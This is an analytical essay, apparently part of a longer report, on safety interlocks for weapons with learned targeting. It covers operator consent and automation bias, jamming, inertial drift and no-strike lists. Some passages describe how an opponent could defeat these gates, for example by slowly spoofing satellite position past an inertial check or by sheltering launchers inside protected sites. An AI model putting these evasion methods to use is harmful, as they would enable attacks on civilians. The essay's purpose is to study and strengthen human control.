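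Enemy use of protected sites is a stronger reason for an override. If the list were permanent, an opponent could put rocket launchers in a hospital courtyard and know that no munition would attack them. A hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical role. The attacker must normally give a warning first and allow a reasonable time for the misuse to stop, and any attack must still be proportionate. The warning usually leaves time to amend the list before launch. A senior commander and a legal adviser could both sign a temporary removal for one site, and the entry would return automatically when the removal expired.

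This is probably all the flexibility commanders need for a loitering munition that chooses its own targets, and nobody should be able to override the list while the munition is in flight. If soldiers come under fire from a hospital and cannot wait for an amendment, their commander can still consider a weapon that a person aims. A ship with a missile seconds away may have no such alternative, so there is a reasonable case for giving its captain an override. But the captain would have to rely on the ship's own picture of the sky, and on the Gettysburg that picture showed a returning jet as an incoming missile.

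## Is an operator's consent independent of the recommendation it approves?

The operator of a loitering munition relies on a picture of the ground that comes mostly from the munition itself. Attack consent is the only gate that could stop an attack on an ambulance inside the permitted area, because the operator can look at the image and refuse. The protection this gives depends on how often operators refuse when the recogniser is wrong.

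### A switch and a judgement

The attack-consent gate combines a switch with an operator's judgement. The switch is physically independent of the recogniser, because the learned software does not have the code that opens it. If the recogniser's computer fails and sends a stream of attack requests, the switch blocks them all.

The operator's decision to send the code is a judgement, and it isn't deterministic because the same person may decide differently when tired. To count as an interlock, the decision would need a measured failure rate and a basis in independent information, meaning evidence that the recogniser neither selected nor produced.

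Suppose the munition films an ambulance at dusk and the recogniser labels it an armoured truck. The operator sees the label, a score of 0.97 and the highest-scoring frame, which is probably the one in which the ambulance looks most like an armoured truck. If each of 100 independent frames had a 2% chance of misleading a careful observer, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was misleading, though the real figure would be lower because successive frames resemble each other. An operator who is shown the highest-scoring frame may therefore see a misleading one, even if they would have judged 98 of the 100 correctly.

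A computer's suggestions also influence where people look. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly shuffled the list of possible matches from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent more time on whichever print the algorithm seemed to have ranked first. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI-based sorting can also narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice.

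More evidence does not help if it comes from the same source, as in the review before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

### Putting a number on dependence

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for errors that follow from earlier errors. Swain and Guttmann published it in 1983 as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Let $k$ be the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing earlier has influenced them, and $a$ the degree of dependence on an earlier task. If the earlier task went wrong, the chance that the next one does too is

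$$P = a + (1-a)k.$$

THERP has five levels of dependence, with $a$ equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The method describes successive human actions, so applying it to a recogniser and its operator goes beyond its original purpose. The next table does this for an operator who would err 5% of the time when working alone, and for the munition that makes nine wrong requests inside its area in 1,000 sorties.

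| Dependence | Chance that the operator repeats the error | Wrong attacks in 1,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5% | 0.45 |
| Low | 10% | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 19% | 1.7 |
| High | 53% | 4.7 |
| Complete | 100% | 9 |

An analyst who assumed independence when dependence was high would underestimate the number of wrong attacks by a factor of ten.

The levels are rough. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) note that Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for them and that engineers have used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, but each was based on only one or two joint failures. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different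 parts of the display. A newer model from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, instead examines how a first failure changes the context of later actions. A wrong label changes the context in this way, because the operator starts by asking "is this an armoured truck?" instead of "what is this?"

Chemical plants use a stricter rule. In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply their probabilities of failure on demand. They usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, and they count it as a safeguard only if the operator has a clear alarm, a written procedure and enough time, commonly ten minutes or more. The alarm must also not depend on the equipment whose failure started the accident. If a tank overflows because its level gauge has stuck, an operator who relies on the same gauge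 doesn't count as a safeguard.

By this rule, an operator who sees only the recogniser's label and its chosen frame should get no credit for catching the recogniser's mistakes. This case is worse than the stuck gauge in one respect, because the operator sees a mislabelled ambulance as a confident recommendation to attack. If the operator had separate evidence and enough time, designers could defend multiplying the recogniser's error rate by one in ten, but not by the one in a thousand they use for a mechanical lock.

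### How often people follow a wrong recommendation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reported the first large military-themed experiment. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on its advice more than those who knew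 almost nothing or a lot.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show it, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77% right during practice, against 52% for the civilians, and guessing would have scored 50%. Training in AI may therefore explain less of the difference in switching than skill at recognising aircraft, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove that difference.

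Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds counted, and treat this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, nearly every easy round with AI advice.

People deferred much more in the simulated drone strikes of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot that called itself fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The reversal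 rate and the drop in accuracy together imply that people who had been right gave up the right answer about 53% of the time. The task was a memory test without feedback, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to imitate real target identification.

Medical studies have the advantage of testing professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

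Rearranging the THERP formula gives the dependence that each result implies:

$$a = \frac{P-k}{1-k}.$$

| Group and task | Wrong without misleading advice | Wrong with misleading advice | Implied dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Comparable civilians, aircraft | 48% | 66% | 35% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 18% | 55% | 45% |
| Volunteers, simulated drone strikes | 28% | 66% | 53% |
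| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 80% | 75% |

The estimates are approximate. The aircraft estimates use practice scores as the unaided error rate, and the radiologist estimates are probably too high because correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists in the comparison cases. Even so, no group is close to zero dependence, and most are closer to THERP's high level than to its low one.

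### When people resist the machine

Other experiments found little or no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers, but that more detailed information removed this difference.

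This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But operators can be reluctant to approve strikes in general without being able to spot the wrong ones. An operator who refuses a random third of all requests prevents a third of the wrong attacks, but also a third of the proper ones. The explanations that made participants more willing to approve would help only if they raised approval of correct recommendations more than approval of incorrect ones.

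In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot scenes for the Australian Army's research centre to test software that labels objects on a screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). The labels made no significant difference to participants' choices. The scenes were simple enough for participants to trust their own eyes, which is consistent with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it from the start.

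Professional stakes also seem to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had little reason to check the AI's recommendations.

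Rejecting a system's correct output can also kill people. When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake when they accepted their system's misidentification of friendly aircraft.

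### Seconds per target

People may review recommendations differently in war than in a laboratory. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, reportedly more than 37,000 in the first weeks of the war. The magazine's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

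Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions were made in seconds are probably wrong. Drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the decisive human choice was setting a threshold, which applies to every target and cannot catch a mistake about a particular one.

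At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, but at ten minutes each, the same list would take almost 6,200 hours, or more than 770 eight-hour shifts. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, the time available for each target would fall by a factor of about 180.

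Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that, during the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to deliver targeting information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Brad Cooper's statement during the war that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". They also note that an Army corps had earlier used Maven to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003. These figures don't show how long anyone examined a target before approving it, and the smaller staff may have left out people who would have noticed an error.

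### Judging before seeing the label

Warning people that an AI can err does little to stop them from accepting its wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, volunteers classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. Without help, they got one type of image wrong 4% of the time. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice on that type, the error rate was 35%, and a warning that the AI could err lowered it only to 32%. A warning takes no time during an attack, but it would not make an operator's consent independent enough to serve as an interlock.

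A designer could instead ask the operator to identify the object before the label appears. This need not take long, since participants in the aircraft experiments had 7 to 10 seconds for each picture. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people read X-rays before and after receiving AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These losses are much smaller than those of the radiologists who rated mammograms, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap only to making a judgment before seeing the AI's.

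A design that locks the operator's first answer is stronger than one that only asks the operator to judge before seeing the recogniser's label, because participants in the drone simulation also judged first and then changed their minds. The operator picks a category from a short list and cannot revise it, so the label cannot influence the choice. A simple comparator then releases the consent code only if the operator's category matches the recogniser's.

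The drawback is more false inhibits. An operator who errs 5% of the time would block about 5% of proper attacks, and one who errs as often as the cadets did in practice would block 23%. The operator's and recogniser's errors also remain partly dependent, because a half-hidden ambulance is hard for both to identify and the operator knows that the recogniser has flagged something.

### A separate view of the target

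Giving the operator another sensor is the most direct way to restore independence of information. A second drone with an infrared camera would see the vehicle from a different angle and in different light, so an odd shadow would be less likely to mislead both the operator and the model. Switching to the second drone's picture takes seconds if it is already overhead, but the operator waits five and a half minutes if it has to fly ten kilometres at 30 metres per second.

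The munition's own camera can provide part of the benefit with almost no extra equipment. A fixed rule could send the operator the last 30 seconds of wide, unlabelled video instead of the frame the recogniser selected. This removes the selection effect, but the operator still sees the scene through the same lens in the same poor light. The evidence for either design is indirect, and comes mainly from the lower dependence that Yang and Park estimated for actions on different parts of a display and from the Australian result for people who could rely on what they saw themselves.

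### Planted mistakes

An interlock needs a known failure rate, which could be measured by planting false recommendations. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that embedded artificial targets in real sonar images of the sea floor. Thirty-six trained military personnel accepted or rejected an automatic system's cues during a day without sleep. Their detection accuracy held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, so a tired operator's confidence is weak evidence that a decision is correct.

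Smith and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of wrong cues that a person accepts, and a military unit could do the same. To show with 95% confidence that an operator accepts fewer than one wrong recommendation in ten, the unit would need to plant 29 mistakes and have the operator accept none of them. If one recommendation in 20 were a planted mistake, the test would take 580 recommendations, or about 19 hours of work at two minutes each. Showing that an operator accepts fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 planted mistakes per operator, which is impractical.

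Plants might also keep operators alert. Smith and colleagues cite a luggage-screening study in which people found more threats when the system's false alarms were noticeably unlike real ones. However, obvious errors can also make people distrust a system that is usually right. In a live weapon, plants add the risk that consent to a fictional target could reach the munition. The hardware that separates plants from real requests would become part of the safety-critical path, so most of the tests would be safer in training exercises.

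### A second person

Adding a second operator, which seems the simplest remedy, works only if that person has evidence separate from the first operator's. Suppose two operators see the same wrong recommendation, each has high dependence on it, and neither influences the other. Each approves it with probability 0.525, so both approve it about 28% of the time, which leaves 2.5 wrong attacks per 1,000 sorties. If separate evidence lowered each operator's dependence to THERP's low level, both would approve it about 1% of the time, leaving fewer than one wrong attack per 10,000 sorties.

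Operators reviewing the same recommendation should also answer without hearing each other, because a colleague who gives an opinion first can evidently sway a judgement as much as a machine can. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Nearly all of these 30 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite.

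Two people who work at the same time take little longer than the slower one would alone, but they double the staff. If each wrongly refuses 5% of proper attacks, together they block almost 10%. When they work in sequence, the target may change during the second review. For a vehicle like the requisitioned bus, each extra minute adds about a 1.7% chance that it has stopped being a lawful target.

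## Does confining the learned component defeat its purpose under jamming and time pressure?

Armed forces most want learned targeting where a person can't keep control, because an opponent is jamming the radio link or a missile is arriving too fast for anyone to examine it. The same conditions disable several of the gates meant to confine the software. Without a link, a loitering munition cannot receive the operator's consent or a recall. Without satellite navigation, it cannot compare its position with a boundary. If the gates stay closed, the munition circles until its battery runs low, and the jammer has defeated it. If the designer lets them open, they provide no protection while the recogniser is operating without human supervision.

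Opponents may also reject the same limits. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. In *Ukranian Drones* (Chivers, 2025), a report for The New York Times Magazine, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov argues that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. For a country in that position, every proper attack that an interlock blocks may lead to deaths on its own side.

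The strength of this objection depends on what the learned software contributes. The interlocks remove little of its value if that value comes from steering, but most of it if it comes from choosing targets without a person.

### What jamming does to piloted drones

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers into its target by watching live video. Jajcay (2025) kept statistics during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team and reported them in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. In 43% of sorties, the drone hit its intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31%, and Ukrainian jamming did so in about another 3% because nobody had warned the team. Including missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference lowers the success rate to between 20% and 30%.

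These figures give a rough idea of what jamming cost the team. If the sorties lost to jammers had succeeded as often as the others, the hit rate would have been

$$\frac{0.43}{1 - 0.31 - 0.03} \approx 65\%.$$

This was one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, and its commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly active. Other units may have lost fewer drones to jamming.

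*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, drew on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. Operators put the success rate at 10% to 15% for most missions with cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, and at 30% to 50% for highly skilled pilots. Portable jammers around valuable targets typically cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone during its final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

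### Handing over the last few hundred metres

Ukrainian companies responded with automatic guidance for the last part of the flight:

1. The pilot flies towards the target and finds it on the video while the drone is still outside the jammer's range.
2. The pilot places a cursor on the target and flips a switch, which hands control to a small computer on the drone.
3. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, and another steers the drone towards it.
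4. The pilot can correct or cancel the attack while the link lasts. Once it fails, the drone continues without anyone.

Chivers watched a crew use this method against a warehouse in the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The crew sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator agreed on the building, and the pilot flipped the switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone inside.

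CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on these figures, which do not come from a controlled trial. The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet claims that over 70% of its automatically guided attacks are direct hits.

The figures are at least consistent with each other. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a unit needs $1/p$ drones per hit on average. That is five to ten drones at the lower success rates and fewer than two at the higher ones, close to CSIS's report that one or two drones now achieve what used to take eight or nine.

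Jamming alone probably doesn't explain a gain this large, because removing all of it would have raised Jajcay's hit rate by only about half. Some of the rest may come from helping less skilled pilots, who struggle to hit a moving vehicle when the signal arrives two or three seconds late. However, Chivers reports that a Ukrainian captain who introduces new technology into a brigade, along with other technicians, said AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

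The technology has still spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the problem Jajcay described. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Its maker says that people select the target and that the drone is hard to jam.

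In all these designs, a person picks the target before the software takes over. The reported gains therefore come from tracking and steering, which the interlocks leave to the learned component.

### Which interlocks survive a jammer

A jammer affects only the gates that depend on radio signals from outside the munition.

| Interlock | What it depends on | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Launch consent | A wire to the launcher | None |
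| Acceleration and airflow locks | Sensors in the fuze | None |
| Time limit and cap on attacks | A clock and a counter | None |
| Filter for radar signals | A receiver that only listens | Strong noise may hide the target's signal |
| Area limit and no-strike list | A position fix | Usable for minutes with inertial sensors |
| Friend-or-foe check | A radio reply | Friends may appear silent |
| Attack consent and recall | A radio link | Lost |

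Inertial navigation lets the area gate work for a while without satellites. The munition measures its own acceleration, and a computer adds up the measurements to get its speed and then its position. No jammer can interfere with this, but small errors accumulate. If the accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount $b$, the position error after $t$ seconds is

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2.$$

An example is an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, and a permitted area one kilometre square. To be safe, the gate rejects any point closer to the edge than the possible position error.

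| Time since the last satellite fix | Possible error | Share of the area still usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 metres | 93% |
| 2 minutes | 72 metres | 73% |
| 3 minutes | 162 metres | 46% |
| 5 minutes | 450 metres | 1% |

After five and a quarter minutes, the gate can't approve any point in the square. An accelerometer ten times as accurate would extend this to almost 17 minutes, though errors in measuring the munition's direction would shorten both times. The gate remains safe as the error grows, but it blocks more and more attacks that it should allow.

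Cameras can replace satellite navigation on longer flights. Chivers describes a module from the American company Vermeer that compares camera images with stored terrain maps, so it neither sends nor receives a signal. Such a system can safely steer the munition, but if it relies on a neural network, it should not also supply the position the area gate uses. The designer then has to give the gate better inertial sensors or accept a shorter search.

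The effectiveness of jamming varies by place and over time. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers attribute the improvement to modernised satellite equipment.

Jamming does not affect a fibre-optic cable, so a cable can preserve live consent, which no sensor inside the munition can replace. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-controlled drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag on obstacles, though, and Jajcay notes that a drone can't circle a target without risking a tangle, which makes cables a poor fit for a loitering munition. In 2025, a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range.

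The designer also has to decide what the munition does when its link fails. If the operator must renew consent every second, jamming makes the munition abort, just as a recall would. This is the safer choice, but it gives the opponent an easy way to stop every attack. If consent instead lasts until a timer expires, the attack can continue, but the operator cannot cancel it while the link is down.

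### Consent given before the link fails

Locking on to a target before entering the jammed zone is a compromise between live control and a search without an operator. The operator has seen the specific target and approved the attack, but cannot change that decision later.

The risk grows with the length of the final flight. Chivers reports that NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, increased the range of its automatic attack from 400 metres to 2,000 by summer 2025. At 30 metres per second, 400 metres takes 13 seconds and 2,000 metres takes 67. For a vehicle like the requisitioned bus, which stays a lawful target for an hour on average, the chance that this changes during the approach rises from about 0.4% to 1.8%. The extra range lets pilots attack from outside a wider belt of jamming, but it also makes the time between their consent and the impact five times as long.

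The tracker may also switch to another object. In NORDA's demonstration, a drone repeatedly closed in on a moving car, but the car was alone, in daylight and always in view. Traffic, trees or smoke would make the task harder. When the pilot once turned the drone around, the screen briefly offered a lock on the van the pilot was sitting in. A fixed gate could have blocked that lock because the van was too close to the launch point.

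A similar gate could limit the rest of the attack. When the operator consents, the gate hardware would store the target's estimated position and start a timer. Over a 17-second, 500-metre approach, the inertial sensors in the example above would add only 1.4 metres of error. If the munition measured the distance to a building accurately at lock, the gate could confine the attack to a small circle around the building. But a truck moving at 80 kilometres per hour could travel almost 380 metres in those 17 seconds. The circle would have to cover that distance, so it might also include a civilian car to which the tracker had switched.

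Cheap drones already contain at least one check of this general kind. CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian guidance system that requires a PIN code before each mission to activate its targeting function. The code stops anyone who captures the drone from using that function, but it does not check what the drone attacks.

Prior consent can't cover a target that nobody has seen. The founder of X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, told Chivers that its software can attack soldiers with or without a person's involvement. Pilots can abort attacks on targets the software has chosen, but if communications fail, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. It is unclear whether this has happened. An attack-consent gate would prevent such attacks, and the military would lose whatever they might have achieved.

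### Seventeen seconds to stop a missile

Defence raises a different problem, because a ship's crew may be connected to its launcher by wire but have no time to decide. If a ship detects a missile 5 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in about 17 seconds.

Assume that the radar needs 4 seconds to establish a reliable track, that the ship's interceptor averages 500 metres per second, and that the interceptor must destroy the missile at least one kilometre from the ship. The missile reaches that distance 13.3 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs 2 seconds to get there. The ship must therefore fire within 11.3 seconds, which leaves the crew 7.3 seconds to decide once the track is established.

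If the captain wants time for a second shot, including 2 seconds to see whether the first has hit, the first interceptor must reach the missile within 9.3 seconds of detection, when the missile is 2.2 kilometres away. The interceptor needs 4.4 seconds to fly that far, so the crew has only 0.9 seconds to approve the first shot, and an operator who takes three seconds leaves no time for a second.

Unlike a loitering munition, the ship has no safe state, so its designer can't treat holding fire as harmless.

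One reply is to let the captain approve a defensive mode in advance for a limited time and sector. In this mode, the system may fire only at objects that fixed radar rules identify as fast, low and approaching. An operator watches and can stop it, but if the operator is too slow, the shot goes ahead. Suppose that the operator can react in time in 60% of cases and never makes a mistake. If every shot requires approval, the ship fails to fire at 40% of missiles. If the operator can only cancel shots, the ship fires at every missile that the system detects, but 40% of mistaken shots also go ahead.

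Against slower targets, a person can still approve each attack. A propeller-driven Shahed attack drone flies at roughly 50 metres per second, so it takes about 100 seconds to cover 5 kilometres. Varenikova (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, describes a test in which AI detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot of an interceptor drone could have. The pilot ordered the interceptor to follow the replica, then pressed a button for the final attack. SkyFall, the interceptor's maker, claims dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall.

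Fedorov has said that technology from another company, MaXon, automates 95% of the interception process. That figure is the share of the work done by software, not the hit rate. An operator still selects the target and authorises the attack. SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that launch automatically after a radar detection, which would remove part of this human control.

Faster drones leave less time to engage them. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv engage jet-powered drones on their final approach. If such a drone flew at 150 metres per second and a gun could reach it at 1,500 metres, the engagement would last ten seconds.

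Interceptors can also lose their links without enemy jamming. *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) reports that problems with Starlink threatened recent progress in intercepting drones. In November, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a related service for governments, affected crews who intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used Starshield had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, in an earlier *Ukraine Drone Brief*). A local crew with a wired consent switch would not need a satellite link, but it would have to stay near the launcher.

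### How many vetoes are worth adding?

Every veto prevents some false releases and causes some false inhibits. As an invented example, suppose a learned recogniser generates 1,000 firing requests over many engagements, 900 against missiles and 100 against friendly aircraft. Suppose also that the vetoes act independently and that each blocks 70% of the wrong shots that reach it and 3% of the proper ones.

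To compare the two errors, the designer has to decide how bad a false inhibit is relative to a false release. The second-to-last column shows the total error when a false inhibit counts as a tenth of a false release, and the last column shows the total when the two count equally.

| Vetoes | False releases | False inhibits | Total harm, inhibit counts 0.1 | Total harm, inhibit counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
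| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 33 | 57 |
| 2 | 9 | 53 | 14 | 62 |
| 3 | 3 | 79 | 11 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 103 | 11 | 104 |

With the low weight, three vetoes give the best result, narrowly ahead of four. A low weight may suit an attacking munition, because a blocked attack often wastes only the munition and some time. With equal weights, one veto is best. If a missed missile counted five times as much as a wrong shot, even one veto would do more harm than good.

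Some checks can still be worthwhile, because the result depends heavily on how often a veto blocks proper shots. A missile is unlikely to send a valid friendly reply, so an IFF veto should rarely block a shot at one. If it stopped the same 70% of wrong shots but blocked only one proper shot in 1,000, it would prevent 70 false releases and cause about one false inhibit. It would be worth having even if a missed missile counted fifty times as much as a wrong shot. For defence, designers should look for a few fast vetoes that rarely block shots at real missiles, and leave out checks that require observing the target for a long time.

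### Opponents who learn the rules

An opponent who knows how a gate works can try to close it or, worse, open it in the wrong place. Jamming satellite navigation leaves the munition without a position fix, while spoofing gives it a false one. If spoofing shifts the measured position by 500 metres, the area gate may permit an attack on a village outside the boundary.

The gate can detect a sudden shift by comparing the satellite fix with its inertial estimate. With the accelerometer described above, a jump of 500 metres within a minute far exceeds the expected error of 18 metres. An opponent could instead move the false position by slightly less than 18 metres each minute. If the gate corrected its inertial estimate from the satellite fix every minute, the error could exceed 500 metres after half an hour. Shorter flights and a receiver that checks where the signals come from would make this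 harder.

An opponent could also exploit no-strike lists by parking launchers inside the blocked areas. The circle around the hospital in the earlier example has a radius of 150 metres and covers about 0.07 square kilometres. In a town with five such sites per square kilometre, the circles would cover 35% of the ground if none overlapped. The law forbids using hospitals to shield military objectives, but the ban alone would not protect soldiers from launchers placed there.

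The interlock causes only part of this loss. Even without a list, a commander would have to consider the people in the hospital before attacking a launcher beside it. The list mainly prevents attacks that might have been lawful after careful review.

Opponents can also hide until a timer expires, or fly a missile below the speed at which an automatic defence responds. Crews can change time limits and thresholds between missions, so that an opponent who knows the rule does not know its current values. A slower missile could also give a person time to examine it. At 100 metres per second, it would take 50 seconds to cover the last 5 kilometres.

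### What a confined weapon can still do

Pre-approved areas, supervised defence and learned steering preserve much of what armed forces want from these weapons, but not all of it.

| Task | Possible without a live link or time for individual approval? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Following a target that the operator has picked | Yes | The lock expires after seconds |
| Striking a fixed depot far behind the front | Yes | Someone approves its position before launch, and the gate has an accurate fix |
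| Searching for enemy radars | Yes, for as long as the area gate has an accurate position | A fixed filter recognises their signals |
| Stopping an incoming missile | Yes | The captain has activated a defensive mode |
| Searching for lorries or soldiers | No | Someone would have to approve each target |
| Cancelling an attack after the link fails | No | Only a timer or another onboard limit can stop it |

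The depot strike is the least certain entry among those marked "yes". Ordinary inertial sensors are not accurate enough for a drone that flies for hours without satellite navigation, so its area gate would need a better sensor or separately assured camera-based navigation. X-Drone's founder says its software already uses computer vision to find and hit oil tanks at the end of long flights, but that does not make the software reliable enough to control the gate.

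The most serious loss is the search for lorries and soldiers. Axe reports that medium-range drones with AI targeting began to strike Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026. A confined drone can still attack a lorry that an operator picks out before the link fails. If the link fails first, the drone would have to let the lorry go, even if it was carrying ammunition to the front.

Armies could still carry out some of these attacks by extending the link with relay drones or, over short distances, by using cables. They would be unable to carry out others, and a commander who is losing ground may consider that unacceptable. But Varenikova reports that telling friendly forces from enemy combatants remains a major challenge for these systems. Removing the consent gate would therefore give the software the most freedom with the targets it is least able to identify.

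## Should the learned component itself be assured instead?

Safety engineers disagree about how much to rely on improving the learned component and how much on the barriers around it. In a weapon, the two approaches mostly prevent different accidents, so neither can replace the other. A loitering munition would still depend much less on someone catching its mistakes if its recogniser almost never mistook an ambulance for an armoured truck.

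### Guarding a network or making it trustworthy

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two approaches as the ends of a continuum. Under the dependability perspective, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before they rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with simpler components. Developers who take the trustworthiness perspective try to show that the learned part itself behaves well.

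Fuze gates and runtime monitors follow the dependability perspective. Engineers can fully assure a guard such as an area gate, but a guard that has to know what is nearby usually needs learned perception too. For example, a simple program can check whether a car's planned route would hit anything on its internal map, but not whether the map shows everything on the road.
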